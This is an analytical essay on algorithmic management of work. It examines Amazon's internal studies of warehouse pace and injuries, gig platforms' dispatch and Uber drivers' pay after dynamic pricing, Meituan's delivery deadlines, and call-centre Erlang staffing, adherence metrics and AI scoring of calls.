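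To explain the pattern, Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that frailer workers also tend to be slower. The committee treated this as blaming the injured. In survival analysis, the word is a technical term for unobserved differences in risk, and such differences surely exist. But if a given speed injures only the frailest tenth of the workforce, the speed is still part of the cause. Amazon's own ergonomics handbook defines ergonomics as "fitting the task to the human", which would include fitting the pace to frailer workers.

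Turnover may also distort the comparison. In his opening letter to the company, Sanders cited press reports that it was as high as 150% a year. If many workers who get hurt trying to keep up then quit, an unusually large share of the fast workers who remain will be people who can work at that pace without getting hurt.

Core AI knew that comparing fast workers with slow ones was not enough, and its tables in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C* include a better test. Warehouses are unexpectedly busy or quiet on some days for reasons unconnected with who is at work. After adjusting for staffing, hours, season and the mix of workers, the team picked out the busiest 5% and quietest 5% of days. Pickers handled about 20 more items an hour than usual on the busiest days and 29 fewer on the quietest. Core AI then estimated the effect of speed on injuries using only the changes in speed linked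 to these unusual days, a method economists call instrumental-variable analysis.

The table converts both sets of results into the change in recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year when the pace falls by ten items an hour. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Picking | Stowing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faster and slower workers | +0.37 (0.31 to 0.44) | +0.29 (0.24 to 0.33) |
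| Using unexpectedly busy and quiet days | +0.14 (−0.31 to +0.58) | +0.12 (−0.13 to +0.36) |

With the better method, the apparent safety benefit of working faster shrinks by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Core AI's own test is therefore weak evidence that working faster protects people. Because its ranges are wide, it is also weak evidence that pace is harmless. For pickers, slowing down by ten items an hour might do anything from preventing 0.3 injuries per 100 workers a year to adding almost 0.6. Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that each extra 100 items in a shift raises injury risk by less than 1%, an effect too small for Core AI's test to detect.

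The busy-day method also works better for sudden accidents than for injuries that develop slowly. A tendon that gives way on a quiet day may have been wearing out for months, but the method would count it as a quiet-day injury.

Core AI also found that longer gaps between pods went with fewer injuries among pickers but more among stowers. This weakens the case for applying Soteria's proposal to both jobs, and it equally weakens any claim that the gaps make no difference.

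Core AI acknowledged two important limits. It had data on how fast people worked but not on the rates they were supposed to reach, and it conceded that a high target might make workers rush and get hurt. It also could not follow a person over time. It matched each worker's speed to injuries on the same day, so a picker who slowed down because her back hurt and then reported the pain would count as a slow worker with an injury, making slow work look dangerous. One man in Pennsylvania told the committee that he had made 212 picks an hour before hurting his shoulder and could make only 55 afterward.

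Austin Nichols, a member of the Core AI team, testified in October 2023 that Soteria had failed to control for other factors that changed at the same time as the ones it studied. He also rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had caused injuries to fall. The first criticism is fair, given how much changed in March 2020. But Core AI's written study covered only the proposal to slow the pods. Its data also begin in May 2020, after the steep fall in injuries, so they cannot be used to determine what happened when the write-ups stopped.

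These criticisms also do not explain the decisions of 2020, when leadership turned down Soteria's first proposals. The recorded reason was productivity, and the methodological objections came two years later. The company conducted both studies on its own operations, so the missing raw data is a serious gap.

Instead of slowing the pods, Core AI looked for measures that would not substantially reduce output. Amazon approved a trial in which newer workers attended short sessions on stretching, lifting and wellbeing every two weeks instead of monthly. It concluded that the trial reduced musculoskeletal disorders. Workers told the committee that nobody could lift the way the videos demonstrate and still meet the required pace.

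### Injury rates, robots and the regulators

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the paper. It also argues that speed is unlikely to cause injuries, since injuries have fallen while deliveries have become faster. From 2019 to 2023, its rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made people miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. The company credits better equipment, such as height-adjustable workstations, and software that directs people to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It reports that the software cut cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder.

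Those improvements matter, and the software is a rare example of an optimiser that takes some account of workers' bodies. The argument about delivery speed is weaker. Amazon says that faster delivery comes from storing goods closer to customers and handling them in fewer steps, not from pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast a picker works, and a fall in injuries while deliveries get faster doesn't show whether her pace is safe.

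The choice of 2019 as the starting year also flatters the trend. These are the committee's figures for recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon's injury rate in 2019 was 24% higher than in 2017, which puts the 2017 rate at about 7.3. By 2023, the rate was about 10% below the 2017 level. Nearly all of the fall since 2019 came in 2020, when Amazon suspended discipline for several months, and the rate rose again in 2021.

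Amazon prefers to compare itself with other large warehouses because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The committee replies that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses have 1,000 or more, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of workers in American warehouses of that size, so the company is largely comparing itself with itself. Amazon's injury rate was nearly double the rate for all other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. This difference can't be attributed to pace alone, since the firms may also differ in shift length, turnover, the goods they handle and how fully they record injuries. The committee accuses Amazon's first-aid clinics of keeping cases out of the injury records. Amazon denies this and says that a federal investigation found only small clerical errors.

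Robots seem to change the kind of injury as well as the number. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses and found about 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic ones but 77% more minor ones. This may be because the robots take over long walks and heavy loads and leave people to repeat one movement more often. Consistent with this explanation, a 2022 Amazon study found a strong correlation between productivity and injury in robotic warehouses that handle small goods, and a weak one or none in several other kinds of building. However, this was a simple correlation, which an Amazon witness later called unreliable because it didn't account for factors such as how long people had been in the job.

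Regulators have had mixed success in acting on this. Washington State's labour department cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over sites in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. At Kent, inspectors judged that 10 of 12 work processes created a serious hazard for backs, shoulders, wrists or knees, and the state fined the company $60,000 (The Seattle Medium, *Amazon Warehouse Fined $60K For Hazard*). The department classed that violation as willful because it had already cited Amazon for similar hazards elsewhere. In March 2023, a federal judge ruled that the company could not delay repairs while it appealed (GlobeSt, *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade*, 2023).

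Amazon then won the appeal in July 2024, when Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations after a long hearing. According to a trade group's account, the Washington Retail Association's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), he found the company's safety programmes robust, the state's evidence unpersuasive, and no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The board upheld the dismissal that October, and the state said it would appeal to superior court, as The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports.

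The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard witnesses from both sides, including testimony against Soteria, while the Senate staff held no comparable hearing. But he was deciding whether the state had proved that particular jobs at three sites were hazardous. Even if a regulator fails to prove that, the pace may still injure people, particularly if the effect is small for each worker and spread over hundreds of thousands of them.

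In December 2024 the US Department of Labor settled its ergonomics cases against Amazon, which agreed to pay $145,000 and take measures against ergonomic hazards across the warehouses that federal inspectors cover. In early November 2026, New York's labour department opened an investigation at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers, where the union says Amazon has sidestepped one state safety law and ignored another. Open Society Foundations, which funds the union's work, reported the investigation in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

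### What is known about cause

The dispute arises partly because Soteria and Core AI measured different things. Core AI examined whether people get hurt more when they handle more items, while Soteria's most striking results concern the threat of punishment for handling too few. Both could be right. A strong, practised picker may work fast all year without harm, while a colleague with a sore wrist gets hurt trying to avoid the write-up that would get her fired. In that case discipline would cause injuries mainly among slower workers, and comparing workers by speed would make fast work look safe.

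The events of 2020 remain the best evidence that management policy affects injuries. Amazon relaxed monitoring, discipline and leave within a few weeks, and injuries fell further than they ever had. The new policies very likely contributed, but nobody can say how much of the fall came from each of them and how much from other effects of the pandemic, including injuries that people never reported. The speed of work alone probably has a harmful effect too, though its size is unknown. The evidence for this is the link between repetition and strain that Elderwand and Soteria both found, the rotation pilot and workers' accounts.

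Amazon could settle much of this with an experiment. It could switch off automatic write-ups at randomly chosen sites for six months, or lengthen the gap between pods at some sites but not others, and track injuries over the following year. With hundreds of warehouses and millions of shifts, it could detect effects that no outside researcher could. Soteria's team asked to try new time-off rules at a few sites and to slow the pods in a pilot, but the company declined both requests.

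## Pay, time pressure and risk in gig work

Amazon pays its pickers for the minutes their scanners record as idle. Gig platforms hand out short jobs through an app, mostly to people they do not employ, and usually pay only for the job. Drivers and couriers also tend to supply the vehicle and fuel and bear much of the risk on the road. A dispatch system can therefore improve the service by using more of what the platform doesn't pay for, such as the time workers spend waiting.

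### How a platform matches a job to a worker

Suppose a driver has been online for 25 minutes when the app offers her £9 for a trip. The passenger is ten minutes away, the trip takes 20 minutes, and fuel and wear will cost her £2. The figures are invented, but most ride-hailing and delivery platforms go through steps like these:

1. Forecast. The platform predicts where and when customers will order, and may offer bonuses to bring workers online. If it brings in too many, customers get faster pickups and the surplus workers wait unpaid.
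2. Offer. Software compares open requests with free workers and chooses who gets which job. The worker usually buys the fuel for the drive to the pickup and for the trip back from a remote drop-off.
3. Price. The platform sets the customer's price and the worker's pay. When pay varies from trip to trip, the worker's income becomes harder to plan.
4. Expected time. The platform promises the customer an arrival time. If the kitchen is slow, the courier may have to ride faster to keep the promise. Limits can also ignore the weather: Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, report an interviewee's account of Indian warehouses where the time for a task stays the same in intense heat.
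5. Acceptance. The worker takes the job or declines it. Declining means more unpaid waiting, with no guarantee of a better offer.
6. Rating. The customer scores the worker, and low scores can reduce future work. Hsieh, Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being*, cite research in which ratings discouraged drivers from using dash cams, because passengers who disliked the cameras left poor reviews.

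If only the drive to the pickup and the trip count as work, the driver in the example earns £18 an hour. If the 25 minutes of waiting also count, she earns £9.82 an hour, or £7.64 after her costs.

Published dispatch models show which of these costs the software takes into account. Every few seconds, software at the ride-hailing company Lyft gathers all open requests and free drivers and scores each possible rider-driver pair. It then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each rider and driver at most once. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which sending the nearest driver to the first rider results in 12 minutes of total driving to pickups, while waiting to match two riders together reduces the total to eight. This also saves drivers fuel and unpaid time, so better matching can help both riders and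 drivers.

The contents of the scores matter more than the matching method. Lyft's system learns the scores from a reward equal to the driver's earnings in dollars when she gets a trip and zero when she is idle. Because the system looks ahead, it also takes some account of earnings that a bad match would delay. The reward does not include fuel or danger.

Other models include less of couriers' welfare. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) maximises platform revenue while keeping couriers' average travel distance low. Suppose an order is worth €20, the courier gets 20%, and the customer gets a 10% refund for late delivery. The platform keeps €16 if the food is on time and €14 if it is late, so a courier's half-hour wait outside a restaurant costs it nothing unless the wait makes an order late. *When to Match* (2026), which tests its method on food-delivery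 data from Shanghai, minimises only the total delay beyond the promised time. Both are research models, and a platform that used them might add other safeguards.

### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber's fares in the UK used to depend on distance and time, and the company took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

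In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' pay before and after the change. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and used records it had obtained from Uber through legal requests on behalf of 258 drivers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. A UK employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, counts all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The researchers adjusted these averages for inflation but did not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs:

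| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driving to pickups and carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The share of logged-in time that Uber treats as work, roughly the first row divided by the second, fell from 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, the lower rate for active time would have cut hourly pay by about 66p. The other £2.48, nearly four-fifths of the fall, came from longer waits.

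Averages can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers looked separately at 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but in the printed figures it is smaller. They may not have adjusted this group's figures for inflation, which would explain the mismatch.

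In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it does "not recognise the figures". It said that its average share of fares has been stable for several years and that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. The study partly supports the first claim, since Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, while losses on others held the mean down. A stable share is consistent with the fall in hourly pay, which comes mainly from time without any fare.

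The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is less convincing. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model does worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and models trained on several other old years predicted 2024 well. Uber also changed some of the fields in its records in 2022, which may partly explain the −54. Within the new system, a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new patterns in time.

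Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Their volunteers are a small fraction of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed in the same period. Drivers told the researchers about an influx of newcomers, which would lengthen drivers' waits under any pricing system. Even if newcomers caused the longer waits, Uber's incentive would be the same, because extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and add very little to its costs.

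### Delivery times on Chinese platforms

Food delivery adds a deadline. Meituan, the largest platform in China, delivers more than 60 million orders a day, and at lunchtime one courier may carry five. *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), written by the company's engineers, describes a dispatch system that runs every 30 seconds across a whole city. The system predicts the route each likely courier would take with a new order added, then scores the match on measures such as how late the food would be and how much further the courier would travel. It then searches for the assignment with the best total score.

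The system adjusts the weight of each objective during the day by comparing results with a target:

new weight = γ × shortfall + (1 − γ) × old weight

The shortfall is zero if the system has met the target, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight responds. With γ at 0.5, an old weight of 1 and a shortfall of 2, the new weight is 1.5. The target is the average of past results for that city and time of day, plus an offset that managers can adjust. As at Amazon, the target therefore tends to rise when people work faster. An objective can gain weight only if it has a measured value and a target, and the paper describes neither for road danger. In extreme weather the system becomes more risk-averse, but the risk it calculates is the risk of poor delivery performance.

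From 2019 to 2022, the average time from order to delivery fell by 21%, travel distance per order fell by 24%, and the number of orders a full-time courier delivered each day rose by 109%. If these averages describe the same couriers, they rode about 60% further per day (2.09 × 0.76 ≈ 1.6), so their exposure to traffic rose even though the average trip became shorter.

Not all of this harmed couriers or came from the software. Waits at restaurants fell by 16%, so some of the saved time did not require faster riding. Meituan's savings on courier payments come to about one cent per order, and a courier who delivers twice as many orders at nearly the same rate earns much more in a day. The software was also not the only cause, since demand doubled over the period. When Meituan tested single components of the system against a control group, the gains were small. The adjustable weights cut travel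 distance by 0.92% and raised the on-time rate by a third of a percentage point.

Liang and colleagues give no accident figures in their results. A September 2020 investigation by the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. It also cited Shanghai police data showing that accidents killed or injured a courier every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but showing that shorter limits made it more dangerous would require accident rates per courier or per kilometre from before and after the limits changed.

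The platforms responded within days. Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, announced a button that would let customers give the courier five or ten extra minutes, and Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of leeway. In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told platforms not to base performance requirements on the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery time limits. Meituan's average delivery time still fell between 2019 and 2022, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the guidance, since actual times can fall while the permitted time grows. Meituan could choose to put less weight on punctuality, as it did during the pandemic, when it tolerated late deliveries and set its system to prioritize completing orders over delivering them on time.

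### Strain and wellbeing

There is less direct evidence on how gig workers feel than on their pay. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 drivers and couriers in Indian cities. They asked each person once about their wellbeing and performance, their trust in the platform, how intensely algorithms controlled their work, and supportive practices such as training and fair pay. They then used double machine learning, which predicts people's answers from characteristics such as age, experience and main platform, then looks for relationships among the parts of the answers that those predictions don't explain.

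Workers who reported more supportive practices also reported more trust and, through it, better wellbeing, at every level of algorithmic control. The link with performance was about half as strong at moderate levels of control as at low or high ones. The paper attributes the stronger link at high levels to clear and transparent rules, but its questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was. The study therefore offers some evidence that supportive practices still matter under heavy algorithmic control, but very little about transparency. Its result for wellbeing depends on the method, since an ordinary linear model gave a negative effect. Like the surveys of European workers, the study cannot establish cause.

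In *I work hard for the algorithm*, Duggan, Gruda and Ojo (2026) compared gig drivers with drivers in conventional jobs at firms such as FedEx and Domino's. They analysed 6,505 reviews that American drivers posted on the job site Glassdoor between 2015 and 2020, and measured strain by the share of words like "anxious", "tense" and "pressure". Gig drivers who were happier with their pay used more of these words, but there was no such link among conventional drivers.

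Duggan and colleagues suggest that gig drivers earn good pay only by working under a stressful system of bonuses and changing prices. Alternatively, drivers who are satisfied with their pay may work longer hours, which the reviews do not record. Word counts are also crude, since a reviewer who wrote "no pressure, no boss" could add to the strain score. The study did not measure algorithmic control itself, so it cannot separate the effects of that control from those of other features of gig work.

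Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. In interviews with the second group, they heard that orders slow down just as a worker nears the threshold for a bonus. Workers believe that platforms do this deliberately. The researchers did not measure the slowdown, and it could have an innocent explanation, because many workers will approach their bonus late in a busy period, when demand is falling anyway. Order records could settle the matter if someone compared couriers in the same place at the same minute, some one order short of a bonus and others far from it.

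The interviews are better evidence of what workers experience than of how the software works. One interviewee said that a food-delivery worker lost 3,200 rupees over a single customer complaint. Some drivers said that the app makes no allowance for traffic. Most workers thought that people, such as a team leader or "a team in Bangalore", decided on orders and pay. They could be partly right, because people choose the objectives and the bonus rules even when software assigns each order.

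### What flexible hours are worth

Many gig workers like the work, and the most persuasive evidence for the platforms is that people can choose their own hours. In Duggan and colleagues' data, gig drivers were less satisfied with their pay than conventional drivers but rated their work-life balance higher, and their reviews contained slightly fewer strain-related words overall. One electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had been unemployed before joining a platform and could now support his family and pay off his debts.

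*The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, some of whom had worked for Uber, estimates what this freedom is worth to American Uber drivers. The economists used hourly records of when drivers worked and what they earned to infer the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times, and how much it varied from week to week. A parent might drive for $12 an hour on most Tuesdays but want $40 when a child is ill. The economists estimated that drivers' gain from the work, meaning their pay minus the lowest pay they would accept, is more than twice what it would be under less flexible arrangements.

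In an experiment reported in *Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Mas and Pallais offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and schedule. Most would not give up pay to set their own hours instead of working a regular weekday schedule, but the average applicant would give up 20% of their wages to avoid an employer who sets the schedule at a week's notice. Many people may therefore value gig work mainly as a way to avoid such schedules. This experiment and the Uber result can both be right, because people who choose to drive for Uber probably care more about flexible hours than the average applicant does.

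Even if workers value flexibility highly, that does not justify every other term of the job. A platform could let people choose their hours and still pay them for waiting or give them more time for deliveries in the rain. Longer delivery limits would not reduce flexibility, though paying for waiting probably would, because the platform would likely have to limit how many people can be online at once.

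### Why accepting a job says little about its terms

Uber's reply that drivers see their pay before they accept implies that acceptance shows the terms are good enough. The estimate by Chen and colleagues also relies on drivers' choices, because it assumes that people log in when they value the expected pay more than their time. Such choices are some evidence that drivers benefit, since someone who has another job and still drives every Saturday probably gains from it. But an accepted offer shows only that the job looked better than the alternatives at that moment.

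The driver in the earlier example has already lost 25 minutes when her £9 offer arrives. If she accepts, she will earn £7 after costs for half an hour's work, or £14 an hour. If she declines, she will have to wait longer. She is right to accept, even though she will earn only £7.64 an hour over the whole session. Similarly, once she has bought her car, she may keep driving as long as fares exceed fuel and wear, even if she would not buy the car again.

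Poor alternatives have a similar effect. Kumar and Narayanan found that many workers had few options besides gig work. If a local factory closes, drivers will accept lower offers, and a system that treats acceptance as satisfaction would rate those offers as satisfactory.

Drivers may also accept jobs because they fear that declining will bring them fewer offers. One told Binns and colleagues that after two refusals and a quiet spell he would think, "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". This fear is enough to make people accept jobs they don't want, even if it is unfounded. It is not known whether Uber's software really holds back offers from drivers who decline. The drivers whose pay held up under dynamic pricing had somewhat higher acceptance rates, but taking more trips can raise hourly pay even if refusing carries no penalty.

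Personalised offers could weaken the evidence further. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. A platform that can predict the lowest pay a driver will take could offer her just above it, so that she would accept nearly every time but gain almost nothing from each job. Binns and colleagues do not show that Uber does this, but a high acceptance rate could not rule it out.

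Finally, drivers accept or decline offers one at a time. If one driver refuses a bad offer, the platform can send it to the next, so she loses a fare and the price stays the same. Kumar and Narayanan saw workers refuse together during their fieldwork in Delhi. Couriers who said the platform had cut their pay while new hires earned more switched off their apps as a group. Some whose pay had not changed joined them, and the company raised its rates.

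## Call spacing, scoring and strain in call centres

A gig platform can let its couriers wait because this costs it almost nothing, but a call centre usually pays its agents by the hour, including the time they spend waiting for calls. Agents may also use that time to drink water, finish their notes or recover from a caller who shouted at them, but the standard staffing calculation counts it only as spare capacity.

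### From a call forecast to a roster

The software starts with a forecast of how many calls will arrive in each half-hour and how long each will take. If it expects 100 three-minute calls in a half-hour, that makes 300 minutes of talking in 30 minutes, so on average ten agents will be busy at once. This average is the traffic intensity, A, measured in erlangs. The unit is named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who published his queueing formula in 1917.

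Ten agents would not be enough, because calls arrive at random and often bunch together. The manager therefore sets a service target. Many centres aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, according to injixo's *Erlang calculator for contact centers*, a glossary from a software vendor. The Erlang C formula gives the probability P that a caller has to wait when N agents are working:

P = X / (X + Y)

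X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

Y = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Each term in Y is the relative likelihood of a certain number of calls being in progress while at least one agent is free: 1 for no calls, A for one call, A²/2! for two, and so on. X is the combined relative likelihood of every situation in which all the agents are busy. A second formula gives the share of callers who get an answer within T seconds, where H is the average handling time in seconds:

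Service level = 1 − P × e^(−(N − A) × T / H)

Here e is about 2.718, and the term containing it is the share of queuing callers who are still waiting after T seconds.

Call Centre Helper's *Erlang C Formula* works through this example by adding one agent at a time. Eleven agents answer 39% of calls within 20 seconds, 12 answer 64% and 13 answer 79.6%, which just misses the target. With 14 agents, X is about 4,015 and Y about 19,041, so P is 0.174 and the service level is 88.8%. Holidays, sickness, training and meetings take up about 30% of paid time, so the centre divides 14 by 0.7 and puts 20 people on the roster. The software repeats this for every half-hour of the week and looks for a cheap set of shifts that covers them all.

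### How a larger centre loses the gaps

Occupancy is the share of agents' logged-in time that they spend handling calls, or A/N. With 14 agents it is 71%. Each agent takes a call every 252 seconds on average and spends 180 of them on the call, which leaves 72 seconds before the next one. The same formulas give very different working conditions when ten times as many calls arrive:

| Calls per half-hour | Agents | Answered within 20 seconds | Occupancy | Average gap between calls | Calls that start with no gap |
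|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 89% | 71% | 72 seconds | 17% |
| 1,000 | 107 | 82% | 93% | 13 seconds | 38% |
| 1,000, with an 85% cap on occupancy | 118 | 99% | 85% | 32 seconds | 5% |

The first two centres have the same target and the same three-minute calls, but agents in the larger one have lost most of their rest. Random peaks and lulls partly cancel out in a large centre, so it needs proportionally fewer spare people. Ten separate centres with 14 agents each would employ 140. If the firm merged them, 107 agents could meet the target, but their time between calls would fall by more than four-fifths. Call Centre Helper's *Erlang Calculation* explains that when calls arrive at random, a centre can meet its service level only if agents spend some time waiting for calls. Agents rest during that time, so when a centre needs less of it, they can lose rest without anyone deciding that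 they should.

The last column matters because gaps between calls are uneven. When a caller has to queue, the first agent to finish takes the call without a pause. At 93% occupancy, this happens on more than a third of calls.

A cap on occupancy restores some of the rest between calls. With a cap of 85%, the larger centre needs 118 agents, about 10% more, and the average gap rises to 32 seconds. Almost all callers also get an answer within 20 seconds. But a program that minimises staffing cost subject to an 80% target for such answers will not schedule 118 agents unless someone enters the cap as a hard constraint. That is easy to do. The staffing tool in pyworkforce's *Solving Queue Problems with ErlangC* takes maximum occupancy as an input, and its example sets it to 85%. The cap changes nothing in a centre with 100 calls per half-hour, because occupancy there is already well below 85%.

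The 85% figure is a rule of thumb. Call Centre Helper warns that agents above it are likely to burn out and that their calls may take longer, but it cites no study. The right number surely depends on the calls, since resetting passwords all day is different from talking to bereaved families. If calls do take longer, high occupancy also costs the firm money. An increase from 180 to 190 seconds per call would require six more agents in the larger centre, which is more than half the cost of the cap.

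Erlang C assumes that callers never hang up, so it tends to overstate how many agents a busy centre needs. A centre that schedules fewer agents to correct for this will leave them even less time between calls.

### Handling time and adherence

Because shorter calls need fewer agents, managers also watch handling time closely. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers about this kind of management in 2022 and early 2023. Twenty-two worked in the UK, for the telecoms company BT or the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece. The researchers recruited them through personal approaches, union contacts and other interviewees. Many of the BT workers belonged to a union, and all but one of the workers in Greece were migrants, so the interviews can't show how common a complaint is.

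They do show how the metrics affect a working day. A worker in Greece said that handling times had become so short that he had to take the next call while still writing notes on the last. BT tracks "adherence", the share of time an agent follows the roster, and a call that runs five minutes into a break lowers it even though the agent can't hang up. Another BT worker described an older colleague who listened to the customer before starting the work on the computer. His cases took too long, and the company eventually managed him out. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pressure on a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one, but this colleague kept taking the time to listen.

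Some workers also got round the system by putting heavy objects on their keyboards or moving the mouse every few minutes to appear active, or by turning their cameras away.

Dencik and colleagues mainly found that workers tend to "see through" the technology to the people and business models behind it. Many said that whether a system was tolerable depended on the manager. One BT worker said that a bored manager could decide to monitor a new statistic, and a former or current supervisor said that directors' priorities changed every month and that each change put pressure on the staff below. Several workers accepted measurement as a normal part of call-centre work. Dencik and colleagues conclude that debates about algorithmic management should focus less on the technology itself.

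This helps correct accounts that blame only software, because a lenient manager can ignore a two-minute lapse in adherence, while a hostile one can search the same records for a reason to get rid of someone. But workers can judge only what they see. They know which supervisor complained about a late break, but few are likely to know that a staffing calculation left them 13 seconds between calls. Even a kind supervisor can't lengthen that gap without more staff. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence about discipline and scoring than about the pace of calls.

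### Scoring every call

Supervisors used to evaluate call-centre agents by listening to a sample of their calls, but software can now score every call. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers. In UK telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents work under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that estimates how positive or negative a conversation is (sentiment analysis). The share of agents whose calls are scored for sentiment may be lower, because the survey figure is for recording.

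Employers argue that scoring every call is fairer than scoring a sample. Suppose scores vary by about 15 points from call to call and a supervisor hears five of an agent's 400 calls in a month. The average of those five will typically be off by about seven points by chance. With all 400 calls, the error falls below one point. But scoring more calls reduces only random error. If the software takes five points off every call because of the agent's accent, her monthly average will still be five points too low, and it will look more reliable than the supervisor's.

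Union representatives at eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that they suspect this kind of bias against some accents and against neurodivergent staff. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Developers and managers typically reply that the software analyses only the technical content of calls. The interviews cannot show who is right, but an employer could test for accent bias fairly cheaply by having people with different accents read the same script and comparing their scores.

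According to the representatives, sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For someone whose bonus makes up a tenth of her pay, that would be about 4% of the total. In some centres an agent can ask a manager to review a bad score, and workers there seem less hostile to the software, though those employers may be better in other ways too. Many managers have only a limited understanding of how the scoring works.

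Some systems assess more than sentiment. *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on a Guardian investigation, reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British provider of advice on wills and probate, uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of each call. Managers receive percentage scores and pass or fail marks, which they use partly to find ways for staff to sell more. Many of the callers have just lost a relative. One worker objected to "being monitored absolutely every word that you say", as opposed to an occasional compliance check. The Co-op says the AI is a support tool and doesn't make decisions. That may be true, but the criteria still have a great deal of influence when managers base decisions on the scores.

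There are few figures on how any of this affects strain or turnover. The Eurofound study that Aloisi and De Stefano cite links performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict, but it covered employees of all kinds. Pannini and Benassi describe pervasive sentiment analysis as a source of considerable stress, but they don't compare sick leave or resignations before and after it was introduced. An employer that introduces scoring one team at a time could make that comparison from its own records.

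### When a welfare measure becomes surveillance

An employer worried about strain might try to detect it directly. Software could use the pitch, loudness and speed of an agent's voice to estimate how stressed she is after each call. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system could give her a five-minute break or show an on-screen message coaching her to slow down. The system would then take some account of strain, which the staffing formula leaves out.

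The harm done by the software's mistakes would depend on how the employer used the results. Suppose 5% of calls leave an agent stressed, and the software detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 calls it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If an alarm only gives the agent a five-minute break, a false one does her no harm, and the firm loses five minutes of work. If the alarms also go into her personnel file, all 135 may make her look unable to cope, even though 95 of them are false.

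Once the system stores a stress record under each agent's name, a manager choosing whom to promote or lay off has a reason to look at it, even if the employer never planned that use. Agents who suspect this will try to sound calm for the software as well as the caller, which adds to the strain and makes the readings less accurate. Those most afraid of losing their jobs would have the strongest reason to hide how they feel.

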